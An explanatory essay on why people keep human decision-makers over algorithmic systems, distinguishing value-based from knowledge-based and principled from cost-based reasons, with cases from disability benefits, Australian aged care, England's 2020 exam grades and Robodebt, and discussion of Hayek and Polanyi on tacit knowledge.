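# Principled and cost-based reasons for keeping human decisions over algorithmic decision systems

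## Automated decisions and the two kinds of reason for keeping a human

An algorithmic decision system is software that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a decision, a score or a recommendation. Government agencies and firms use such systems for benefit claims, bail, hiring, credit and school grades. When an agency or firm proposes to automate more of this work, somebody has to judge whether a person should stay in the process. People give two different kinds of reason for keeping one. Some care how the decision is made, and want a person to make it or at least answer for it. Others say that the person has information about the case that the system lacks. People often make both claims in the same sentence, even though the claims need different evidence.

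### A claim for disability benefit

In the United States, an adult qualifies for federal disability benefits if a medical impairment that will probably last at least a year, or end in death, prevents them from doing substantial paid work. The claim starts at a field office of the Social Security Administration, which runs the programme. When the office passes the file to the state agency that makes the medical decision, a predictive model automatically scores it to identify claims with a high probability that the claimant is disabled and a good prospect of getting the evidence quickly. The Social Security Administration's instructions to staff, *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), list the information the model uses: the alleged impairments in the claimant's own words, medical sources, tests and medications.

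A high score only moves the claim up the queue. Koudou and Dely (2022), in *Quick Disability Determination Cases*, a research note from the agency, explain that a flagged claim goes within one working day to an experienced adjudicator, who applies the same standards as in any other case and may still refuse it. In fiscal year 2020, the model flagged 7.1 percent of about 2.1 million cases. The median flagged case took 13 days to decide, compared with 100 days for the median unflagged case. The wait matters because, among adults who applied in fiscal 2015 and won their claims, 32.1 percent of the flagged group died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5 percent of the rest.

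The governing regulation, the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), limits the examiner to the evidence in the file. If the examiner cannot find fully in the claimant's favour, the claim returns to the ordinary procedure, so no claim is denied on the fast track. A claimant who loses under the ordinary procedure can ask the state agency to reconsider, then appeal to an administrative law judge, an appeals council and a federal court. Humans therefore make the decisions, review them and hear appeals, while the software sorts the claims.

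Australia has arranged aged care the other way round. In the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), the minister responsible described how a qualified assessor examines the older person and enters the findings into the Integrated Assessment Tool, which its developers built on data from 20,000 assessments. The tool then classifies the person's needs. Since 1 November 2025, assessors have been unable to *override* the tool, meaning to make a decision that departs from its recommendation. The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for* reports that a senator, David Pocock, asked officials what the assessors were then for. Humans still review classifications on request, and Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) count 834 such requests by March 2026 in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*,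 a submission to the Australian Senate. Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* reports that by mid-2026 assessors could escalate a doubtful classification but still had no full override.

Some arrangements fall in between. For Australia's disability insurance scheme, the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) provides for an official to approve each person's total budget, based on a needs assessment and a set budget method. The official's decision can be reviewed internally and then by a tribunal. How much the official decides depends on how much the method leaves open.

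### A simple model

A few symbols are enough to show what people disagree about in cases like these.

| Symbol | Meaning | In a disability claim |
|---|---|---|
| X | The facts the system has on record | Alleged impairments, medical sources, tests, medications |
| U | Relevant things about the case that only the human perceives | How the claimant describes getting through an ordinary day |
| Y | The outcome on which the right decision depends | Whether the claimant really cannot do substantial work |
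| Payoff | The worth of the result, given the decision and Y | Paying those who qualify, refusing those who do not |
| V | The worth of having the human in the procedure, apart from the result | A hearing before someone who can answer for the decision |
| C | The extra cost of the human, per decision | Staff time and the claimant's wait |

Two more quantities link U to the payoff. Let K be the amount by which U would raise the average payoff if the human made perfect use of it. K is never negative, since anyone can ignore a useless fact. Let E be what the human loses by handling the facts less well than the system does, through inconsistency, fatigue, prejudice or plain misjudgement. (If the system is badly built, E can be negative.) On a straight comparison of costs and benefits, the human is worth keeping when

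K − E + V > C.

A *value-based ground* for keeping a human is a claim about V. It rests on what people want, or what institutions owe them, in how decisions are made, even if the outcomes are the same. *Procedural value* is the worth people attach to the way a decision is made, apart from its result. Brennan and colleagues offer a hypothetical that isolates this value, although they use the example to make a different point. Suppose a law grants a benefit to anyone whom a particular database lists as a citizen. A clerk and a program will look up the same name and give the same answer. U is empty and K is zero, so anyone who still wants the clerk has to argue from V.

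A *knowledge-based ground* is a claim about U, namely that the human uses relevant knowledge the system lacks. Some of U is *private information*, facts about a case that the human decision-maker sees but the system's data do not contain. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives an example from a system that determined eligibility for a state-provided caregiver. The form had a field for foot problems. An assessor entered that one person had none, because that person was an amputee. The assessor knew about the amputation but had no way to record it in the software.

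The rest of U is *tacit knowledge*, which a person can use but cannot fully state. An experienced examiner may sense that an account is inconsistent without being able to say why. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan write that expert systems, an earlier kind of software in which programmers coded experts' reasoning by hand, failed partly because the experts could not always explain how they reasoned. Later programmers asked people to label examples and let a learning algorithm find the pattern. Both methods are attempts to *formalise* (or codify) knowledge, which means putting it into data, rules or a trained model that a system can use without the person who held it.

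The existence of U is not enough to make a knowledge-based ground good, because K must also exceed E, and it may not. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, describe two judges who both see things in the courtroom that an algorithm cannot. Their overrides look alike from outside, but one judge draws the right inference from the extra facts and corrects the algorithm's mistakes, while the other draws the wrong inference, and an algorithm with the same facts would still disagree.

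U also depends on the human's place in the process. A judge at a hearing will hear the claimant describe an ordinary day, but an examiner who may use only the file will not. British appeals give a rough idea of how much a hearing can add. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, argues that medical evidence shows only indirectly how an impairment affects daily life, and that spoken evidence from the claimant is the most common reason why tribunals overturn refusals of Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit. In more recent government figures, reported in Parallel Parliament's *Personal Independence Payment*, it ranks second. For the first nine months of 2023, 17,500 reversals were attributed to a different conclusion on substantially the same facts, 11,800 to cogent oral evidence and 300 to new written evidence.

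The 11,800 are clear cases of U, but the 17,500 are harder to classify. Tribunal members may have read the facts with a skill that the first official lacked, corrected a careless decision, or simply disagreed. Only the skilled reading would count as knowledge that a system could not match. The split is also approximate because, according to Parallel Parliament, the data give only one reason per appeal.

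### The same two gaps in economists' terms

The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan reach a similar division by asking why risk-prediction tools have disappointed in American criminal justice. A machine-learning tool has the narrow task of predicting y from x, and its builders need data on both. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that in nearly every application, the data don't fully represent either the decision-makers' objectives or the information they have. The algorithm's data are "longer", because it has learned from far more cases than any judge will ever see, while the judge's are "wider", because the judge knows more about the case at hand.

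The gap in objectives includes more than V. An *omitted payoff* is something the decision-maker or the public cares about that the system's objective leaves out, and many omitted payoffs concern results. A judge passing sentence weighs remorse, culpability and what the offender deserves, so a prediction of reoffending covers only part of the decision. It covers much more of a bail decision, which is supposed to depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit a crime. Builders can often fix such omissions. Ludwig and Mullainathan treat racial bias in algorithms largely as an omitted payoff, because society wants fairness and the builder aimed only at accuracy. On their view, a builder who recognises the wider aim can design for it. Procedural value is also an omitted payoff, but if people value having a person decide, changing the software's objective cannot provide that.

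Y also presents problems. Koudou and Dely describe the disability model as finding claims likely to end in a favourable determination, so it predicts the agency's own decision more than the claimant's capacity for work. In other settings, the data record outcomes only for cases decided one way, a problem called *selective labels*. A court learns whether a defendant it released reoffends, but not whether one it kept in jail would have done so. The missing outcomes make K and E hard to measure from past decisions.

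### Grounds with a price and grounds without one

A *cost-based ground* for keeping a human holds only while the benefits of doing so outweigh what is lost by not automating. A *principled ground*, according to its defenders, holds however much automation would save or improve. Either kind of reason can be cost-based or principled, which gives four combinations.

A claimant with a terminal illness may well want a person to hear her out, but may gladly give that up to get a decision in 13 days instead of 100. Her reason is value-based, because being heard has procedural value (V) for her, and cost-based, because she would trade it for a faster decision. Someone else may hold that no agency should decide a person's care without a human who answers for the decision, whatever the saving. That reason is also value-based, but it is principled. In the inequality it works as a constraint that removes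 the options without a human before anyone adds up V and C. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) comes close to this position in calling human oversight essential to protect older people. But if "essential" means that oversight protects people by catching the tool's mistakes, the claim is about U.

Knowledge-based reasons for keeping a human also divide into principled and cost-based ones. The foot-problems form could have had more fields for unusual cases, but each one takes time to design and fill in, and at some point it is cheaper to have an assessor look at the claimant. That reason is cost-based. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a related argument from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, that decision-makers may fairly ignore relevant information when getting it would cost more than it is worth.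 They add that the claimant can often volunteer the missing fact at almost no cost, if someone is there to listen.

The remaining combination, knowledge-based and principled, rests on the claim that nobody could ever record the knowledge. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* gives a version of this claim, saying that nurses, teachers and aged-care assessors use judgement because rules are always incomplete and every client is unique. The economist Friedrich Hayek and the philosopher Michael Polanyi supplied the classic arguments. Even if they are right, the knowledge may be worth very little in a given decision, in which case K is small and a cheap enough system is still preferable. To justify keeping a human however cheap the system is, the argument needs a further premise, for instance that a decision made without such knowledge is not the individual judgement the law requires.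 That premise looks much like a claim about what people are owed.

Writers use the label "principled" differently. In everyday speech a "principled objection" is a moral one, so every principled reason would be about values. When Ludwig and Mullainathan write of "principled ways" to repair algorithms, they mean methodical ways. They distinguish faults intrinsic to machine learning from faults in how people build and use it, and they think most of the failures in criminal justice are of the second kind.

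### What better data can change

The distinction between knowledge and value matters most when the data improve. Robles (2026), in *Social Security expands electronic health record sharing to speed up disability claims*, reports that the disability agency can now obtain complete, structured medical records within seconds or minutes. Software could then use facts that an examiner would otherwise have to gather and read. Ludwig and Mullainathan suggest that courtroom transcripts and video might capture part of what a judge sees. Each such step moves something from U into X. As K shrinks, a knowledge-based reason for keeping a human weakens and may disappear.

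V does not change when the software gets more information. If a claimant wanted a person to hear her case, giving the software her full medical history does not meet that wish. The Australian aged-care tool shows the reverse situation. An older person still meets a human assessor, which may satisfy a modest wish to deal with a person, but anything the assessor notices beyond the tool's fields has no direct effect on the classification. Anyone who wanted a human assessor for their knowledge has therefore lost most of the benefit.

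## Sorting a reason: the questions to ask of it

A caseworker who complains that the software "can't see the whole person" may mean that it lacks some facts about the claimant, or that a claimant deserves a human's attention however much information the software has. Asking four questions in order usually separates these two reasons.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| *Same decisions.* If the system reached exactly the human's decision in every case, would the reason survive? | The reason is value-based, or has nothing to do with deciding | The reason depends on results |
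| *Full record.* If the system could record everything the human notices, would the reason survive? | Missing information is not the problem | The reason is knowledge-based |
| *Price.* Does the reason weaken as the savings or the gain in accuracy grow? | The reason is cost-based | The reason is principled |
| *Which human.* Would any human do? | The human needs authority, or only needs to be there | The human needs skill or direct contact with the case |

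The same-decisions question removes differences in results from the argument. In the inequality K − E + V > C, identical decisions make K − E zero, so the human is worth keeping only if V exceeds C. A disability claimant who values being heard by a judge for its own sake will still want a hearing after learning that software would award her the same benefit. If she wanted a judge only because a judge might catch a wrongful refusal, she no longer has a reason to want one. People tend to slip back into assuming that the software will make a mistake, so it helps to ask about a single finished case in which the software and the official agreed.

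A reason that fails this question depends on results, but it may have nothing to do with knowledge. For example, the sentencing judge cares about remorse for its own sake. If the software aims only to predict reoffending, even a perfect record of the defendant's remorse will matter only insofar as it improves the prediction. The complaint is about an omitted payoff, so the first remedy to try is a different objective. The full-record question identifies such cases, provided that the system can use the recorded facts as well as the human does. Someone who objects that no record could hold what an experienced examiner notices may be right, but is giving a reason that rests on knowledge.

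Asking what someone would accept in exchange for giving up a human decision-maker is useful only if the question includes figures. For example, one can ask a disability claimant whether she would give up her examiner for a decision in 13 days instead of 100, for a decision the same afternoon, or for half as many mistaken refusals.

If a system saves money, that weighs against both value-based and knowledge-based reasons for keeping a human decision-maker. Greater accuracy also weighs against a value-based reason without refuting it, but it directly undermines a knowledge-based reason, which claims that the human would decide better. Someone who says that the examiner knows more, but would keep the examiner even if the system proved more accurate in every sort of case, is relying on something besides knowledge.

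The answer to the which-human question determines what job the human should have. A claimant who wants somebody to answer for the decision may be content with a senior official who has never met her. If what matters is something a visitor would notice in her kitchen, the human has to be someone who visits. The person with the relevant skill may also not be the one who meets the claimant, since an experienced examiner may only read her file and a home visitor may have no medical training. An agency that promises "a human in the loop" therefore still needs to specify which of these people it will provide.

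### Valuing a fixed procedure

Someone can care how a decision is made without wanting a person to make it. For example, someone who values a fixed procedure wants the institution to announce its rules beforehand, apply them to everyone the same way and hold any hearing it has promised.

In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan connect this wish to Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman's distinction between two kinds of arbitrary decision. An official may decide similar cases differently from one day to the next, or an institution may consistently apply a pointless rule, such as picking a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. A fixed procedure protects people only from inconsistent decisions. That protection is still valuable, because people in similar positions can expect similar decisions and can plan around rules that stay the same.

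Valuing fixed procedures can therefore favour a machine. To automate a written rule, an agency has to settle what the rule is, and the program then applies it the same way every time. Two officials may each be consistent and still differ from each other, so a claimant's result depends on which of them handles the file. The program has this advantage only if it follows the actual rule. Programmers make mistakes when translating policy into code, and they may decide for themselves what a vague policy means. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan mention that courts convicted hundreds of British postmasters of theft or fraud over twenty years based on flawed software.

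The value of keeping promises favours a human decision-maker only where the promised procedure includes one. If the American disability agency quietly replaced the administrative law judges who hear appeals with a program, it would break a promise, even if the program decided every appeal as the judges would have. If the legislature instead rewrote the law to provide for automated appeals, and the agency told every claimant in advance, nobody could complain of a broken promise. Anyone who still objected would be relying on a different reason, perhaps that human dignity requires a human decision.

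Equal treatment does not fit the same-decisions question well, because it concerns the pattern of decisions across many cases. A system that exactly copied an erratic official would also copy the official's uneven treatment. Someone who wants equal treatment may prefer a system because it would decide some cases differently from the official.

### When the rule and the case pull apart

People who value a fixed procedure want officials to keep to the rule, while those who value local knowledge want them to depart from it when the case calls for it.

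Suppose two people with the same illness apply for home care, and their forms are identical. Both live up three flights of stairs, which the form has no field for. The first applicant's assessor notices the stairs and awards extra hours, while the second applicant's assessor follows the form. Taken alone, the extra hours were a good decision. But the second applicant has received less than someone in the same position, and nothing on the forms explains why, so it may look to her like favouritism.

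Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that automation forces an institution to choose all its criteria in advance. A human reviewer can consider details that nobody foresaw and the purpose of the rule. That freedom is the benefit of local knowledge, but a fixed procedure exists to limit it. V can therefore be negative in the inequality, because a human who departs from the rule imposes a loss on people who want the agency to apply it evenly. K − E then has to make up for that loss as well as for C.

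Defenders of human judgement cannot simply claim both that officials will apply the rules evenly and that they will know when to ignore them. They have to say which matters more in the decision at hand. An agency can partly reconcile the two by writing exceptions into the rules. It might let assessors add hours for circumstances the form omits, require them to state the circumstance, and tell every applicant to mention any that apply. The second applicant could then mention her stairs, but she could no longer predict her hours from the form alone.

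### Reasons that mix values and knowledge

Applicants often ask for individual consideration. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan imagine an insurer that charges more to cover a bright red sports car because such cars have had more accidents, even though this owner is a highly skilled driver. If she complains that the insurer did not know about her skill, good evidence of her driving would answer the complaint. But any prediction from past cases groups a person with others who resemble her, and more data only makes the group narrower. If she objects to paying for what other drivers did, she will object to the narrower group too. That objection is value-based, and often principled. It also applies to a human underwriter who reasons from the same accident figures, so it gives little reason to keep one.

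Mercy is harder to sort. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an Australian inquiry into unlawful welfare debts, recommended that staff consider each person's circumstances before recovering a debt and respond proportionately to hardship. Software could do much of this if the agency made relief from hardship one of the software's objectives. For example, a program with access to a person's rent arrears and medical bills could suspend recovery when these passed a set level. Insofar as mercy means reaching the right people, it combines a knowledge-based reason with an omitted payoff.

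Some people think mercy must also be a gift from someone who was free to refuse it. On this view, a waiver that a formula triggers is only an entitlement. This reason survives the same-decisions question, because a debtor who got the same relief from a program would still not receive mercy. It also requires an official with real discretion, since one who reads the answer off a hardship table offers no more mercy than the program does. Mercy of this sort conflicts with equal treatment almost by definition, because the next debtor in the same position has no claim to it.

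Accountability can mean that somebody must explain the decision and face the consequences if it was wrong. This reason for keeping a human decision-maker is value-based, because even a correct automated decision may have nobody who answers for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, drawing on Helen Nissenbaum's work, warn that software tends to spread responsibility so widely that nobody seems responsible for a decision. To satisfy this reason, the human needs the power to change the outcome but need not have met the claimant.

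Others want accountability because officials who expect to be questioned may take more care, or because a claimant can more easily get an identifiable person to correct a mistake. These are claims about results, so they would no longer support keeping human decisions if the software already made the same decisions. The claim about care is that accountable officials make fewer mistakes with the facts they already have, so it has more to do with E than with U. The claim about correction may involve U, if the claimant tells the official something new.

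Fear that the software will fail in unusual future cases also concerns results, because there would be nothing to fear if it matched the human even in cases nobody has imagined. The full-record question is hard to apply here, because the human does not yet know the missing fact either. However, the human may be able to recognise that a fact matters when it turns up. That makes the reason knowledge-based, though one cannot tell from a good record in ordinary past cases whether the human has this ability or the system lacks it.

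This fear is usually cost-based, like a reason for buying insurance. Its weight depends on how often strange cases arise and how much harm a bad decision does in them. Keeping a human also helps only if that person handles enough real cases to recognise a strange one. Someone who spends the day approving an algorithm's outputs may lose that ability or never develop it.

### Protecting jobs and avoiding blame

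Some common reasons are neither value-based nor knowledge-based. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) collects explanations of why people prefer human decision-makers. Wanting to stay in control and feeling moral discomfort at an algorithm's judgement are value-based, while believing that certain experts have unique knowledge is knowledge-based. But people also prefer humans because they do not know why algorithms perform well, and because they react more harshly to an algorithm's error than to a person's. Such ignorance explains the preference but gives no one a reason to act on it.

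Protecting jobs can be mistaken for a value-based reason because it passes the same-decisions question: staff would lose their posts even if the software copied their decisions perfectly. It differs from a value-based reason because something outside the decision could satisfy it completely. Equally good work elsewhere in the agency would serve the staff just as well, whereas a claimant who wants a person to hear her gains nothing when an official is redeployed. Protecting jobs may be a good reason to automate slowly, but it belongs to employment policy, and retraining or redundancy pay may achieve more than requiring a human signature on every claim.

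Avoiding blame can be a reason to favor either a human or an algorithm. If the public forgives human errors more readily, an agency has a motive to keep an official in the process in case something goes wrong. An employee may have the opposite motive. Sunstein and Gaffe give the example of an employee who defers to an algorithm's projection to avoid the personal consequences of being wrong.

The claimant does not gain in either case, and the decision may be the same with or without the official. An agency is still likely to describe the official's presence as accountability. To check this, one can ask whether the official can explain the decision and change it, since a scapegoat need only have signed it.

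### England's exam grades in 2020

On 18 March 2020 the British government announced it was cancelling that summer's school exams because of the pandemic. These included A levels, on which universities in England largely base their offers. Schools had entered 274,567 students for A levels, and Ofqual, the exams regulator, had to produce their grades without exam papers. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, an interim report published with the results, explains how it did so.

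Teachers submitted the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved and ranked the pupils in each subject. A statistical model then predicted the spread of grades for each school in that subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if this year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. The ranking determined which pupil got which predicted grade.

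Ofqual had evidence for treating teachers' grades differently from their rankings of pupils. In earlier research, about half of teachers' estimated grades were accurate, a third were too high and a sixth too low. But estimated and actual grades had a correlation of 0.76 to 0.85, so teachers were fairly good at putting their pupils in order. Teachers were optimistic again in 2020, when their grades would have raised the share of A\* grades, the highest, from 7.7 percent in 2019 to 13.9 percent, and the share at B or above from 51.1 to 65 percent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how a pupil would do on a good day.

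Some schools were also more optimistic than others, so without an adjustment a pupil's grade would have depended partly on how generous their school was. Ofqual said the model's main purpose was fairness within the year group. Equal treatment is one reason to value fixed procedures, and in this case it was a reason to use the model.

The case for using teachers' grades was mostly knowledge-based. A pupil whose calculated grade matched the teacher's had much less to object to. A few objections would still have applied, such as that nobody's grade should depend on how earlier pupils at the school had performed.

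Ofqual's design used teachers' knowledge where it was strongest, by feeding their rankings of pupils into the model. A teacher knows her own pupils well but has little idea how generously other schools are grading, so her private information is better for ranking a class than for setting its overall level. But a ranking does not show how far apart pupils are, so a pupil far stronger than any the school had taught before could rank first and still get no more than the highest grade the model predicted for the school.

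Ofqual's model put more weight on teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting past entries as well as current ones, because no statistical model could predict reliably for so few. This was sensible on knowledge-based grounds. But teachers' grades were generous on the whole, so the exception weakened the uniform standard by giving students in small groups a better chance of a high grade. Ofqual acknowledged that this raised results in some subjects a good deal.

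Students received the calculated grades on 13 August. Carr reported in the newspaper Schools Week that the downgrading of nearly 40 percent of teachers' grades had caused an outcry, and that poorer pupils' grades had fallen more. Ofqual replied in *Annex Q* that the adjustments were similar across social groups overall. Better-off students lost more at A and A\*, while poorer students lost more at lower grades.

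On 17 August, four days after results day, the authorities gave way and decided to award teachers' grades (notice on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). The final grade was the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (FE News, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

The reversal does not show that the teachers were more accurate. When Ofqual tested its approach on 2019 data, excluding schools with very small entries, it predicted more than 90 percent of students' grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. But a one-grade error can lose a student a university place. The test also could not include the mistakes teachers would make in ranking students, because schools had not submitted rank orders in 2019. Nobody sat the exams in 2020, so the outcome Y does not exist, and Ofqual wrote "We will never know" about students who thought they would have done better.

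The reversal does answer the price question. In March the government had directed Ofqual to standardise grades across schools, and in August it abandoned the uniform standard once people could see how it harmed individual students. Whatever ministers had said about the standard's importance, they treated it as a cost-based ground.

### Robodebt

The inquiry into Robodebt concluded that a trustworthy automated system must have "human agency at its centre", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*. The details of the scandal only partly support the case for keeping humans in welfare decisions.

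In the Federal Court judgment *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Beach (2026) describes how the Robodebt scheme worked. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services took a benefit recipient's income from tax records and spread it evenly over a period. It compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported. If the two differed, the recipient had to explain why, and the department declared a debt if they did not supply enough information.

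Suppose someone earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job, claims benefits for the other half and correctly reports no income. The tax office records A$13,000 for the year. This averages A$500 over each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits. The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* says students are especially exposed to this error because their academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

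The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to Beach, and recovered about A$751 million of it. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) gives the number of people as 526,000. In June 2026 the court approved a settlement of up to A$548.5 million, in addition to one of about A$112 million it approved in 2021.

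If we apply the same-decisions question, clerks doing all the averaging by hand would have produced the same debts. Those debts would have been just as unlawful, because the legislation required the department to use people's actual fortnightly income.

The same welfare system used another unlawful method, income apportionment, to estimate fortnightly earnings when someone's pay cycle did not match the reporting periods. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) explains that income apportionment relied on individual payslips, whereas Robodebt relied on bulk tax records, and that apportionment produced more than 5.3 million debts between the early 1990s and 2020. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman's Investigation* (2023) found that the agencies had misapplied the law in this way from at least 2003. Looking at each person's own documents did not make the method lawful,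 whether a person or a computer did the calculation.

The value of following fixed procedures explains much more of what went wrong. Parliament had laid down how to calculate income, and the department used a different calculation. It applied that calculation uniformly, so consistency alone did not protect recipients. Carney adds that the scheme reversed the burden of proof, leaving recipients to disprove debts for which the department had no adequate evidence. The government had expected the package that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, but the objection is principled because no saving could have made these practices lawful. Yet a program could have met the objection without a human deciding each case, by using actual fortnightly earnings and claiming a debt only when there was proof.

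The knowledge-based ground explains part of the harm. Before the scheme, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review, staff investigated each mismatch to check whether the person had been overpaid. The new system presumed that every mismatch was an overpayment. An investigator who obtained the payslips would have stopped many false debts. The missing facts were dates and amounts of pay, which software can easily store, but they were hard to get because the department was asking some people about payments up to seven years old. The reason for keeping investigators was therefore good but cost-based, and it would weaken if employers reported every payslip directly.

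Seeing the flaw did not require a caseworker's insight. In 2021 another judge wrote that it should have been obvious to the senior public servants in charge, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. In late 2014, lawyers at the department responsible for social policy had warned the department that averaging might not fit the legislation. Beach notes that tribunal members later rejected averaging in case after case, but the government kept using it.

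Human conduct was part of the failure. In March 2026, Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission announced that two of the six people it had investigated over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct (NACC, 2026). According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, one official intentionally misled colleagues in another department while they prepared the proposal for ministers in 2015, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017.

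So "any human" is the wrong answer to the question of which human to keep. The tribunal members had skill and authority, but their authority covered only the case in front of them. The people who could have helped most were those able to stop the method itself. Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations support this view. It wanted legal advice attached to new policy proposals, real consultation with frontline staff during programme design, published business rules that outside experts could check, and a body with the power to audit automated decisions.

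Carney imagines a scheme with every feature of Robodebt except the illegality. The courts ended Robodebt on a point of law after tribunals, the Ombudsman and parliamentary committees had all failed to stop it. Carney doubts that the old safeguards would have ended the lawful version without a change of government. Opponents of that version could not have pointed to a broken statute, so they would have had to rely more on the two grounds. They would have had to argue that the system ignored facts an investigator would find, or that people should not have to disprove a debt to a machine, and to say how much either objection should count against the savings.

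## Judging the claim that relevant knowledge cannot be formalised

Robodebt lacked pay records that any database could have held. Defenders of human decision-makers often make the much stronger claim that part of what a good official knows could never go into any system, though people who say that knowledge cannot be formalised usually mean something more modest. If the stronger claim is true, it gives a knowledge-based reason for keeping human decisions that better software and data will never weaken.

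### Five claims that sound alike

Suppose an experienced aged-care assessor says, "You can't put what I know into a computer." She may mean any of five things.

| What she may mean | Example | What would remove the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has recorded it | The client lives up three flights of stairs, and the form has no field for stairs | A new field or a written note |
| She cannot state it | She senses that a man is hiding how badly he copes, but cannot say what gives him away | A system that learns from her past assessments |
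| It changes too fast to send | The neighbour who cooks for him fell ill this morning | Faster reporting |
| She has reason to hide it | She distrusts one doctor's letters but will not put that in writing | Pay, job security or confidentiality |
| No system could ever hold it | She says that only a person can understand another person's life | Nothing |

Only the last of these could be a principled reason. The others are about cost or incentives, though they may still be good reasons. To find out which claim she is making, one can ask what would have to change before a system could use her knowledge. If she can name any such change, she is not claiming that no system could ever hold that knowledge.

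It is harder to tell whether she cannot explain her methods or would rather not. A system that learns from her decisions avoids both problems, unless she changes how she decides because she knows it is learning from her.

Writers on business software also conflate these claims. *Corporate Language Model (CLM)* (2026), a proposal for a company-wide AI system, describes the knowledge that makes firms effective as both tacit and undocumented. One of its examples is how senior negotiators close deals, which a negotiator may be unable to explain. Another is the client exceptions buried in a firm's contracts, but these are already written down, so the firm can find them by reading the contracts.

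### Hayek on knowledge of time and place

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was arguing against central planning of a whole economy. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The facts on which a good economic plan depends are scattered among many people, in incomplete and often contradictory pieces.
2. Many of these facts are not scientific. They concern particular circumstances of time and place, such as which cargo ships are about to sail half-empty.
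3. These circumstances keep changing, and economic problems arise only because things change.
4. A central authority would have to work from statistics. Statisticians lump together items that differ in location or quality, and those differences may be what matters for a particular decision.
5. The decision should therefore go to the "man on the spot", who can learn what he needs to know about the rest of the economy from prices.

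The fourth step was much stronger in 1945 than it is now. A planning board could not read a report on every ship, so it read totals. Software can read every record, so it does not need to combine them. Robodebt's averaging is a modern example of the mistake Hayek describes, but checking payslips would have corrected it without anyone on the spot.

The third step is still persuasive where circumstances change faster than anyone can report them, but less so the longer the decision can wait. A disability claim depends on an impairment that will last at least a year, so very little of the relevant knowledge goes out of date in an afternoon. The step is more persuasive for ambulance dispatch, where circumstances can change within minutes and the decision cannot wait.

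Hayek's reasons for writing that the facts can never be "given" to a single mind are practical. He grants that it is "just conceptually possible" for one mind with all the information to reach the solution that prices bring about. He also says that the choice between central and local planning depends mainly on which makes fuller use of existing knowledge. This is a cost-based reason, and it can favour central control once the centre becomes good enough at collecting facts.

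The argument is also limited as a defence of human officials in two other ways. First, Hayek says that a person's special knowledge is useful only if that person makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. Cooperation may be enough, as when teachers in England ranked their pupils in 2020 and a model set the grades. Second, officials have no equivalent of prices. An assessor can see on a visit that a client needs ten more hours of care, but not how badly others need the same hours. The agency has to tell her that through a budget or a rule.

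### Polanyi on knowing more than one can tell

Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, begins with perception. If you look at your finger through a pinhole and move it back and forth, it seems to swell as it approaches your eye. Without the pinhole, it seems to stay the same size, because you also rely on things at the edge of your vision and on movements in your eye muscles that you never feel. Polanyi calls the awareness of such clues *subsidiary* and the awareness of the finger *focal*. His first premise is that we know a thing by relying on clues we are not attending to.

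His second premise is that we often cannot identify the clues. People can recognise one face among a million without being able to say how, and a cyclist may have a completely wrong idea of how she keeps her balance. Polanyi also cites an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but could not identify them.

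A third premise is that stating the rule behind a skill may not help someone learn it. To stay upright, a cyclist must turn towards the side on which she is falling, along a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of her speed divided by the angle of imbalance. Nobody learns to ride from this formula. Similarly, someone who memorises a driving manual still has to learn at the wheel what its sentences refer to. Polanyi concludes that "A wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable", because even explicit knowledge depends on a person who understands and applies it.

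This is a good argument against relying on a rulebook alone. A benefits manual cannot settle every question about how to apply it, and an examiner who has seen a thousand claims will apply it better than a newcomer who has memorised it. But the argument does not show that software cannot acquire the examiner's skill.

### From rules to examples

The argument depends on the unstated assumption that a system cannot learn from examples what an expert cannot state as rules. Polanyi's own account of teaching counts against this assumption. In his example, medical students spend weeks looking at lung X-rays before they can make out the true shapes. Their teachers cannot put the skill into words, so the students must discover it for themselves from examples, and afterwards they cannot put it into words either.

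Unlike the old expert systems, machine learning does not need people to put their knowledge into words. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, write that a trained model's parameters hold something like tacit knowledge, "codifiable to machines but not humans". In the shock experiment, a simple program given a list of the syllables and shocks would soon have found the pattern that the subjects could not report.

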